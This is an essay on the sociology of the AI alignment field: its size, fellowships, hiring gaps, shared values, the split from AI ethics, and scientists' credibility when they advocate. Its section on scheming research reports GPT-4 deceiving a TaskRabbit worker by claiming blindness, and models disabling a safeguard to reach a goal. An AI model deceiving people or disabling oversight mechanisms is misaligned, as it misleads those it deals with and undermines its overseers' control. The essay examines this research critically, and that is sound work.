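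The totals are uncertain too, because they come from staff pages, LinkedIn and, ultimately, intuitive guesses. One research organisation appeared twice in the technical list. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that the list left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. But a researcher at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Another critic noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current figure might be too low by 50 to 100 percent.

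Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026. Growth of 25 to 40 percent would give about 1,400 to 1,500 people by that autumn. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, written in April, refers loosely to "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred others, which must partly reflect a broader definition. BlueDot's figure must also partly reflect one, since it is hard to believe that nearly 1,000 of 1,100 people took the same course. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

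### Which people are scarce

About twenty research fellowships expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, roughly twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 count. If the field grows by 25 to 40 percent a year, it adds about 275 to 440 jobs, or one for every five to nine fellows. Some fellows attend more than one programme, and others return to a doctorate or an existing job, so the actual competition is less severe. But there are still more candidates than jobs, the reverse of the staffing crisis in computer science around 1980.

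Employers still complain of a shortage. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, following up on 31 interviews that yams, Jones and colleagues conducted in 2024. He found that technical organisations had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. They therefore hired only people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on references from trusted people who had worked with the applicant. This makes fellowships valuable, because a mentor can watch a fellow work for three months, but some employers said that was too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

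AI may make it harder for beginners to get hired. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed. The interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. If they are right, fellowships that mainly teach people to run experiments are training them for jobs that may soon disappear. But an organisation that stops hiring juniors will have nobody to promote into senior roles.

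*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* argues that the worst shortage is of managers, organisers and founders. Only about seven fellowships trained people for work other than research, with around 300 places in 2026. A research vacancy might attract dozens of qualified applicants, but other vacancies often attracted five or fewer, out of hundreds of applications. The post also advertised a new residency for such people, run by the organisations Kairos and Constellation, so it may not be impartial. But 80,000 Hours gives a similar example, in which a policy institute received thousands of applications for one round of a fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it.

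Policy organisations have trouble finding people who know how government works. Teichman heard that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how Congress differs from the executive branch, and that they would learn this best by working in government, though he did few policy interviews. *Survey of AI safety* reports the views of 59 people who attended a February 2026 summit on threats to human survival. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent chose technical safety research, while advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices. One critic estimated that the attendees represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject, and objected to presenting their opinions as those of the field's leaders.

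Experienced people from other fields do apply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with seven people on the hiring side and 18 professionals trying to enter the field, who had 15 years of experience on average. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Interviewees on the hiring side described testing applicants' values by asking which events and programmes they had attended, which favours people already in the community. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so they were probably more frustrated than average. Some employers also had good reason to be careful, including one that found people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

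The shortage of managers therefore depends partly on how "qualified" is defined. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* counts only applicants who are competent, strongly committed to the mission and already familiar with AI safety. The universities that insisted on a doctorate in 1980 and then could not find teachers had a similar problem. Someone who decides which research projects to support needs to understand them, but someone who runs a fellowship's admissions may not need to know the field already. Organisations could test this by hiring a few good managers from hospitals or government, teaching them about AI for a month or two, and comparing their work with that of insiders.

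### Companies, universities and governments

AI companies now run their own fellowships. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week for four months, according to *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026). That is about three times the weekly stipend MATS paid in summer 2026, though MATS also covers housing and meals. OpenAI's first safety fellows started in September 2026. They get a stipend, mentors and computing power, but no access to the company's internal systems, according to Postbot's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship*.

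These fellowships lead more naturally to research jobs than to jobs making a company's products safe. Teichman found that companies usually fill the safety jobs with their own experienced engineers, who know how to make a model refuse dangerous requests without making it worse at coding. Outsiders can't practise this because it depends on systems that only the companies have.

Universities and governments also offer ways into the field. The 2025 count included research groups at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and Peking University, where a student can work on alignment while earning an ordinary doctorate. It also included rough estimates of about 75 people working on safety at the UK AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office. Fellowships such as Horizon in Washington and Talos in Europe prepare people for policy jobs.

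The new routes still overlap with the old ones. Pivotal, a fellowship that typically accepts about 3 percent of applicants, says some of its 129 alumni went on to the UK institute, DeepMind or Anthropic's own fellowship, and others to doctorates at universities including Oxford and Stanford. A new employer that hires from the same fellowships may not bring new kinds of people into the field.

### Money, meeting places and supervisors

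Alignment began with outsiders, as the phage group did, rather than with the discontented insiders Frickel and Gross describe. Yudkowsky had no university post, and Bostrom was a philosopher. Leading computer scientists such as Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined later. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016.

Money clearly mattered. Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly what funders spent on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. But funders can pay for another hundred fellows much faster than they can develop another hundred people able to supervise them.

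The career histories and the 2023 survey both support the proposition about recruitment sites, though the funder's choice of respondents probably exaggerates the effect. The survey also suggests that reading matters more than the theory implies. Respondents mentioned six writers, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, a total of 101 times, compared with 82 mentions for university groups. Some may have named two or three writers, but many evidently joined partly because of something they read on their own.

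The field also appears to have changed how it presents itself. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that theoretical foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of the field's notable events between 2005 and 2013 to 6 percent between 2024 and 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. It also notes that "safety" is disappearing from institutions' names. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the "S" in MATS now stands for security instead of scholars. Presenting alignment as a set of experiments or a security problem probably made it easier for engineers to join. But chatbots were spreading to hundreds of millions of people at the same time, which gave engineers a reason to take an interest whatever the field called itself.

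## Shared values and the range of ideas in alignment

People who come to alignment through the same forums, student groups and fellowships have often read the same writers and worry about the same dangers. This helps them work together, but could also lead them to make the same mistakes. A fellowship that scores applicants on how they rank the risks from AI may favour people who resemble those already in the field, as the early tests for programmers did.

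Critics who call alignment a monoculture can mean that its members are too similar in background (such as sex, nationality or training), in values (what they care about most), or in methods (how they look for answers). A field can be diverse in one of these ways but not in another. A laboratory with staff from twelve countries may run only one kind of experiment, while two people who both fear human extinction may disagree about whether to prevent it with mathematics or legislation.

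### How a group can agree too soon

Agreement can cause trouble even among careful researchers who share all their results honestly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this happens in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the model, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment seems better, so only those who favour the new one produce evidence about it.

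Suppose the new treatment really is better, but the two researchers who try it, C and D, both get discouraging results. A discouraging result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, each researcher multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6 for every such result. D starts with a belief of 0.66, which means odds of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. After both results the odds are

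1.94 × (0.4/0.6)² ≈ 0.86,

which is a belief of 0.46. The same calculation for all four gives:

| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Treatment tried | Belief after hearing both results | Belief after hearing only their own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 | 0.56 |

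If the researchers share their results, all four researchers' confidence in the new treatment falls below 0.5. Nobody tries it again, so the mistake goes undiscovered. The chance of two misleading results in the same round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, which is not especially rare. If D hears only her own result, she keeps trying the new treatment, and a single encouraging result would bring her confidence back to 0.66.

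Zollman then ran computer simulations of larger groups, 10,000 for each pattern of communication. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on the better method less often than groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results. But the fully connected groups agreed much sooner.

This effect occurs only under narrow conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) points out that Zollman's better method succeeded 50.1 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. In groups of ten where each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank as groups grew or collected more data in each round.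 With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99 percent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Some questions in alignment are much closer to these conditions than others. A team can run thousands of tests of whether a training method reduces reward hacking in today's models, so it has little to gain from ignoring other teams' results. Evidence about whether the method would work on a system far more capable than its overseers is sparse and indirect. Only a few people may be working on any one approach to that problem, so a few unlucky results could plausibly lead them to abandon a good idea.

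Zollman gave the simulated researchers random starting beliefs. If all four medical researchers had read the same forum and started at 0.45, none of them would have tried the new treatment, whether or not they shared results. For a field that recruits heavily from one community, similar starting beliefs are probably a bigger worry than too much sharing.

### What alignment researchers favour

The most detailed picture of alignment researchers as people is already dated. It comes from an April 2024 survey of about 125 of them by AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results. AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

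Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. About 55 percent called themselves at least somewhat progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative. AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists at the same time. Among them, men outnumbered women by about two to one, and about 80 percent were progressive. They scored higher on compassion, while the alignment researchers put more weight on liberty. So even alignment researchers sampled from these two forums differed from effective altruists in more than their ability to program.

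Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what a model can and tends to do, and interpretability, which examines what happens inside it. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, such as research on designs that could be proved safe. They predicted each other's preferences accurately. Yet they generally thought that existing research covered the plausible approaches poorly, and more than 55 percent wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. This explanation is plausible, but AE Studio specialises in neglected approaches and so has an interest in making it.

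Some evidence suggests that different people would bring different ideas. Women in the survey were slightly less likely to see alignment as a problem of control, and more likely to want other disciplines involved. But men outnumbered women nine to one, and the roughly a dozen women who responded are too few to support much of a conclusion. Among 719 people who applied to MATS for its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes and stated their gender, interest in one branch of interpretability skewed most towards men, and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. These differences may mostly reflect what the applicants had studied. Berg and colleagues also found that personality and moral values predicted researchers' positions on alignment questions better than chance, much as moral commitments predicted bioethicists' opinions.

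One reader who abandoned the survey suspected that other busy people had too, which would leave a rather junior sample. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of respondents had funding for their work, and that some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This is a fair answer to the charge that it surveyed amateurs, but the larger problem remains that people who never visit either forum had little chance of taking part. The field has also probably about doubled in size since the survey.

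*Studying People to Study AI*, a newer survey, gives a better idea of the diversity of methods. Researchers in Canada surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together, and interviewed 17 of them. The 32 technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than researchers in governance or in sociotechnical work, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it. Respondents also said how useful it would be to study various risks with human participants rather than with methods such as automated tests. Technical researchers leaned toward human participants, though less strongly than sociotechnical researchers did.

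The groups used different methods but broadly agreed on values. They gave similar ratings to the seriousness of four possible harms, which ranged from the erosion of people's skills to human extinction. Lack of time and money seems to explain more of the gap between what researchers value and what they do than their preferences do. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3 as obstacles to human studies, but a preference against doing them at only 1.3. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had to give up a study that would have cost $300,000.

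A lack of diversity among researchers sometimes narrows the methods they use. A woman in a highly theoretical group said she avoided human studies because colleagues might dismiss them as "'woman' research". Most interviewees already had some connection to human research, so they may have been unusually aware of the obstacles to it.

### Safety, ethics and who counts

AI ethics, a neighbouring field, focuses on fairness, accountability and the harm that AI already does. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how separately the two fields work. The study searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model. This left 6,442 relevant papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

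The study then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. About 83 percent of the links joined two people on the same side. Based on the separate figures for safety and ethics, about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 joined one of each. If people had chosen their co-authors without regard to side, about half the links would have joined people on different sides.

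The separation is real, but the 83 percent figure may exaggerate it. The study classifies 51 percent of these authors as mixed because their work matched keywords from both lists. Its percentages seem to be consistent only if it excluded these people from the calculation or assigned each of them to one field. Excluding them would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields.

The study also warns that the connections are fragile, since 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 53 percent. Most of the fragility therefore arises because the whole network depends on a few prolific authors, and little of it comes from disagreement between safety and ethics researchers.

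The study is weak evidence that shared values keep the fields apart. Co-authorship can't show who reads, cites or argues with whom. Scientists also write mostly with people in their own laboratories, so two specialties whose members get along well might look just as separate. The study leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, which are very important in alignment. Keywords identify topics rather than communities, so an engineer who protects image-recognition software from tampering could count as a safety researcher without knowing any effective altruists.

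Ethics researchers and engineers disagree partly over values. Some ethics researchers say that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers object that demands for justice are hard to translate into changes to a model. Both complaints have some merit, but a biased hiring program and a deceptive chatbot still have enough in common that the same person could study both.

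Part of the dispute is over what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* defines it broadly, as research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and compares this definition with two narrower ones. The first limits the field mainly to catastrophes, which marginalizes work on bias and privacy. The second treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that analyses how aircraft and power stations fail. This would exclude much of the theoretical work that started the field, including Bostrom's. The paper argues that the broad definition best explains what existing safety research has in common. It also argues that using this definition would reduce harm the most, because funders and officials would judge each project on its merits.

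The broad definition still excludes some work, such as research on whether a government has the right to make certain decisions with AI, unless that research also aims to reduce harm. The claim about results is less secure, because phage researchers made faster progress by agreeing to concentrate on seven viruses, and specialists in catastrophic risk may likewise benefit from a narrow focus. The stronger reason to prefer the broad definition is that it affects whom officials consult. If a committee on AI safety invites only people who fear catastrophe, its members will agree that catastrophe should come first.

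### Talking apes and scheming machines

A more serious criticism is that shared beliefs distort how alignment researchers interpret their results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument by comparing research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. An AI schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people didn't intend. The criticism comes from inside the field, since the team works at the UK AI Security Institute and takes the risks of advanced AI seriously.

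The ape research began with impressive stories. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child, and she learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild relatives in Africa. But Terrace recorded Nim's sessions on video and counted the signs. He found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the right answers, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

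Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get it past a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

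In another experiment, researchers gave models a goal, told them "Nothing else matters", and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. The models sometimes disabled a safeguard to reach the original goal. This shows that they can do so, but a model that was simply following a forceful instruction might behave the same way. People who expect to find scheming, as the Gardners hoped to find language, have less reason to look for the more ordinary explanation.

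A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and accepted much of it. The researcher agreed that measuring how often a model misbehaves requires good controls, because instructions can produce almost any behaviour. But one clear case can be enough to show that a model is capable of something, or to disprove a developer's claim that it always follows the rules. The researcher firmly rejected the complaint about describing models as if they had beliefs and desires, arguing that such language makes papers easier to follow and suits the character a model plays in conversation, whatever is true of the underlying system. I think the distinction between the two kinds of evidence is right, but authors need to say which kind they are offering, and newspapers will often miss the difference anyway.

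Too much scepticism can also mislead a field. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* notes that many twentieth-century scientists avoided explaining animal behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions, partly because they feared treating animals as human. As a result, they underestimated apes, crows and octopuses. A field of sceptics could similarly dismiss signs of planning in AI models that deserve a closer look.

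The comparison with apes identifies real faults, but it doesn't show that shared beliefs caused them. Researchers in a hurry to publish might skip a control condition even if they had no opinion about human extinction. To help find out, researchers could give the same records of model behaviour to people who expect scheming and people who doubt it, without telling them which instructions the model had received, and compare their judgments.

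Terrace's case suggests that good methods can make up for a lack of diverse beliefs. He was an enthusiast, but he changed his mind because he had a complete record that he could count. Alignment researchers don't always leave such a record. In an interview for *Studying People to Study AI*, a year after the comparison appeared, one technical researcher complained that reports of how people had tricked models often gave too little detail for others to reproduce the tricks.

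### Disputes inside the field

People can share values without sharing beliefs, and even those who devote their careers to preventing human extinction disagree widely about how likely it is. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 summit attendees estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25. Someone who says 5 percent may want better testing, while someone who says 95 percent will probably want companies to stop building advanced AI systems.

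Attendees at the summit also disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought the problem could be solved and that developers had dealt with many of the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable ones. Attendees also argued over whether using AI to do alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope.

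Attendees also questioned the field's traditional priorities. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, attendees slightly favored spending less on the risk of AI itself taking over, the concern that started the field, but this preference came almost entirely from those who expected human-level AI after 2032. Some also wanted more work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

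The range of opinion was still narrower than outside the community. Half the attendees gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for when there would be a 50 percent chance of AI that can do more than 90 percent of jobs. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of answers about full automation ranged from around 2045 to beyond 2120. The surveys asked different questions and were separated by two years of rapid progress, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

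The critic who objected to treating the attendees as the field's leaders also said an echo chamber could form when organisers invite people partly because they share certain ideas, ask them to read memos by prominent believers, and then poll them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably formed their views, and even answered the survey, before reading the memos. This reply doesn't address the choice of guests. Another commenter named five groups with distinct outlooks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

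Shared concern also made the early work possible. Bostrom's institute opened about a decade before the field received its first large grants. A young researcher who wanted a secure career had little reason to study how to control machines that didn't exist, and most of those who did thought the problem was important enough to accept the risk.

Zollman's later work helps explain why such people can be useful. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, he found in 2010 that researchers whose strong initial beliefs shift only slowly with evidence can also keep a group from abandoning a good method too early. Early alignment researchers were stubborn in this way about a question that most computer scientists ignored. Their shared values may have narrowed the range of ideas within alignment while widening it in AI research as a whole. Cryonicists have been at least as persistent, though, and stubbornness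 doesn't make an idea right.

A community that benefited from its members' stubbornness has good reason to tolerate stubborn critics. The commenter who named the five groups proposed judging the summit by whether its organisers had invited the few people in each group who disagreed most with the consensus. The commenter guessed that the summit deserved a medium score by that standard, "not great, not terrible".

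## Shared values and alignment's credibility with outsiders

Even if alignment researchers argue freely among themselves, people outside the field must still decide whether to believe them. A machine-learning professor can judge a paper's methods. An official also needs advice she can defend when a senator asks who paid for it. Most people will never read the paper, so they have to judge it by who the researchers are and what they seem to want. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, similarly distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from their credibility with other scientists, who are the only people able to check the work.

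The same reputation can affect these groups differently. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as one step to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes this remark. It also quotes Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety and says that people everywhere else mostly ask, "Who are you guys?"

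### Moral conviction and expertise

In 2022, Ahmed and colleagues began the research for their 2024 *First Monday* article. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, was then giving large sums to effective altruist causes. In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says the team started with Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to find out who did AI safety work. They then analysed four sites where the community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

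They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that the resulting culture fuses moral convictions with factual claims. For example, a forecast that human-level AI is ten years away might persuade a student that no other problem matters as much. If she joins the field and writes forecasts herself, earlier forecasts will have persuaded many of her readers, who may not be the best people to spot a mistake.

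This is a plausible account of how people could come to hold a belief more strongly than the evidence supports, but it doesn't show that this has happened with this belief. Cancer researchers also choose their work for moral reasons and mostly read one another's papers. But they can count how many patients survive, while alignment researchers have no comparable measure of whether they are making a catastrophe less likely.

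Starting from an effective altruist's fund was also likely to lead the team to the part of the field closest to effective altruism. Even there, some computer science professors thought of the fund's money as just a grant and used it to get out of teaching for a term, Ahmed said in an interview in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). Ahmed worries that they never asked about the ideology behind the money. But if they didn't share that ideology, it is hard to see how it could have fused with their findings, although a funder can still influence which questions people study.

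The editors of the journal's special issue told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative or too sweeping. So critics of the tech industry have also found that reviewers from another community can dislike a paper's premises, and have turned to sympathetic colleagues instead.

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) examined how effective altruists claim expertise in tropical diseases, meat grown from cells, and AI safety. The AI case draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism and related movements, and on 15 later interviews. One interviewee said "everybody is self-taught" among the movement's main advocates, but thought they had largely made up for it.

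Their best example is a change of mind by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, partly because few people who should have been well placed to judge its mission endorsed it. A few years later he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. Once he had decided that the outsiders weren't experts, their doubts could hardly count for much against MIRI.

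He was probably right that no such experts existed, and somebody has to be first in any field. But effective altruists were better protected against their own mistakes in global health, where doubters could check published figures, than in forecasting human extinction, where there are no such figures. In 2012, one of their organisations revised its estimate of the benefits of deworming pills after other people found serious errors in the published figures it had relied on.

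The interviews also support part of Ahmed and colleagues' argument. A graduate student in computer science recalled that the case for AI safety had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which concerns how much the welfare of possible future people should matter. Moral conviction evidently helped him choose his subject. Interviews about people's careers can't show whether it also affected his results.

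Members of the community can reply that they took advanced AI seriously when most computer scientists did not, and that AI has since progressed much faster than most experts expected. That record is a good reason to trust their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but a weaker reason to trust their views on how AI will behave or which research will make it safe.

Many members also accept some of the criticism. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what big mistakes the community had made. Transformer reports that their most common complaints were that the community relied on overly theoretical arguments and was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, pointed out that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same actions as deliberately pursuing power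 would.

### Work outside peer review

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for its earlier article on insularity that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Part of the problem is that some alignment researchers publish their findings mainly on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Journals have gatekeepers too, but an editor can send a paper to a specialist who has never met the author.

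Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have a related complaint. They say newcomers to interpretability pay little attention to mainstream conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. Reinventing a method wastes time, and people who do it may miss the papers that explain where the method fails.

The usual defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research notes that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likens to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time for writing. In 2023 Krueger listed three other reasons that researchers outside universities had given him: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning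 papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

Speed is a good reason to post a paper before review, as most machine-learning researchers now do, but not to skip review altogether. Krueger's first reason is close to what the critics object to. Still, submitting papers for review is not very attractive. Reviewers are unpaid, and so many overworked academics were handing papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, condemned the practice.

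Research inside companies goes through a different kind of review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Another former researcher said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If these accounts are right, readers have more reason to be suspicious of a company's reassuring papers than of its alarming ones.

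*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* tries to measure how often outsiders check alignment research. In a pilot study of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The pilot included no ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison, so these figures don't show that alignment is worse than neighbouring fields. New papers can also rarely cite replications of themselves, because other people have to read them first. A fairer test would pick two-year-old papers and look for later attempts to replicate them.

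### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Some alignment researchers now campaign for particular laws or speak at protests outside AI companies. Scientists often assume that such advocacy damages their credibility. Most experiments on this question have studied climate scientists, and the effect depends largely on what the scientist does.

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues asked Americans to read a short biography of Dr. Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and a Facebook post under his name. In some versions Wilson only described new evidence, and in others he called for action in general or for a specific policy. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by one of Kotcher's co-authors, reports that Wilson kept his credibility when he argued for cutting emissions from coal power stations and lost some only when he argued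 for more nuclear plants. The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* quotes Kotcher's conclusion that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate.

But participants rated all of Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment provides little evidence about partisan advocacy. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as a licence to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

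In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) tested how openly expressing political opinions affects scientists' credibility. They showed American participants fictional profiles of academics with posts, based on real tweets, that were neutral or leaned moderately or strongly towards one party. Participants rated neutral scientists the most credible. Strongly Republican scientists lost the most credibility, and participants mostly marked down scientists whose politics opposed their own. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results.

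Two more recent studies of protest seem to disagree. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found that scientists who joined a climate protest were no less credible than those who only endorsed it. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, point out that this study never measured the credibility of a scientist who stayed out of the protest entirely. When they made that comparison themselves, activists did worse. The main results of all these experiments are:

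| What the scientist did | Americans in the sample | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advocated climate action in a Facebook post | 1,235 | No noticeable loss of credibility, except for advocating nuclear power |
| Posted moderate political opinions | 1,700 | Democrats 7% and Republicans 9% less credible than neutral scientists |
| Posted strong political opinions | Same 1,700 | Democrats 11% and Republicans 39% less credible |
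| Joined a protest instead of only endorsing it | 2,856 | No loss of credibility |
| Attended rallies and wrote to politicians instead of giving public talks | 491 | Competence 5.44 instead of 5.65, on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Helped block a railway and got arrested, instead of only teaching and doing research | 636 | Credibility of findings 6.71 instead of 8.15, on a scale from 0 to 10 |

The arrest also reduced trust in other scientists in the same field, from 5.52 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale. Thürmer and colleagues describe the negative effects of activism as small but reliable. The fall in the credibility of the findings looks fairly large to me, but the study's design may exaggerate it. Each participant read about both scientists, which invites comparison, and the one who wasn't arrested also organised lectures and patiently answered students' questions. Some of the gap may exist because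 participants rated that scientist higher for doing those things.

People seem to mind a scientist having an opinion less than they mind one supporting a party they oppose, advocating an unpopular policy or breaking the law. Scientific American similarly reports that only 62 percent of Americans and 51 percent of Germans supported scientists who advocated carbon taxes, and concludes that people are less keen on advocacy for particular plans. An alignment researcher who says that companies should test their models will probably lose little trust. One who chains herself to a company's door may reduce trust in her colleagues as well as in herself. But none of these experiments involved AI researchers, and most people know much less about them than about climate scientists.

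### The effective altruism label

The experiment on political posts may be the most relevant to effective altruism, because people can tell from the effective altruism label which group a researcher belongs to. In 2023, less than a year after Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, alignment researchers were already discussing whether to drop the label. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, helped send a survey to 54 AI safety experts before a meeting of the movement's organisers, and 19 replied.

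A majority of respondents agreed that most organisations with an effective altruism brand should drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. Respondents mentioned "cultiness" among the bad associations, and worried that the movement could steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work. Yet a majority thought that engaging with effective altruism generally made people's safety work better, for instance by improving their reasoning and priorities. Thirteen people answered a question about how outsiders doing important safety work saw effective altruism, and their answers were evenly split between favourable and unfavourable.

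Justen and colleagues warn that they were less likely to know experts who thought effective altruism made safety work worse. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people who view the movement favourably, which makes the majority in favour of dropping its name more striking. But an organisation that drops the label and keeps the same donors may look as if it has something to hide when a journalist finds out. *There is not one public* cites evidence that people are more willing to let scientists influence policy when they think the scientists are acting in the public interest, so hiding a motive could do more harm than having an unpopular one.

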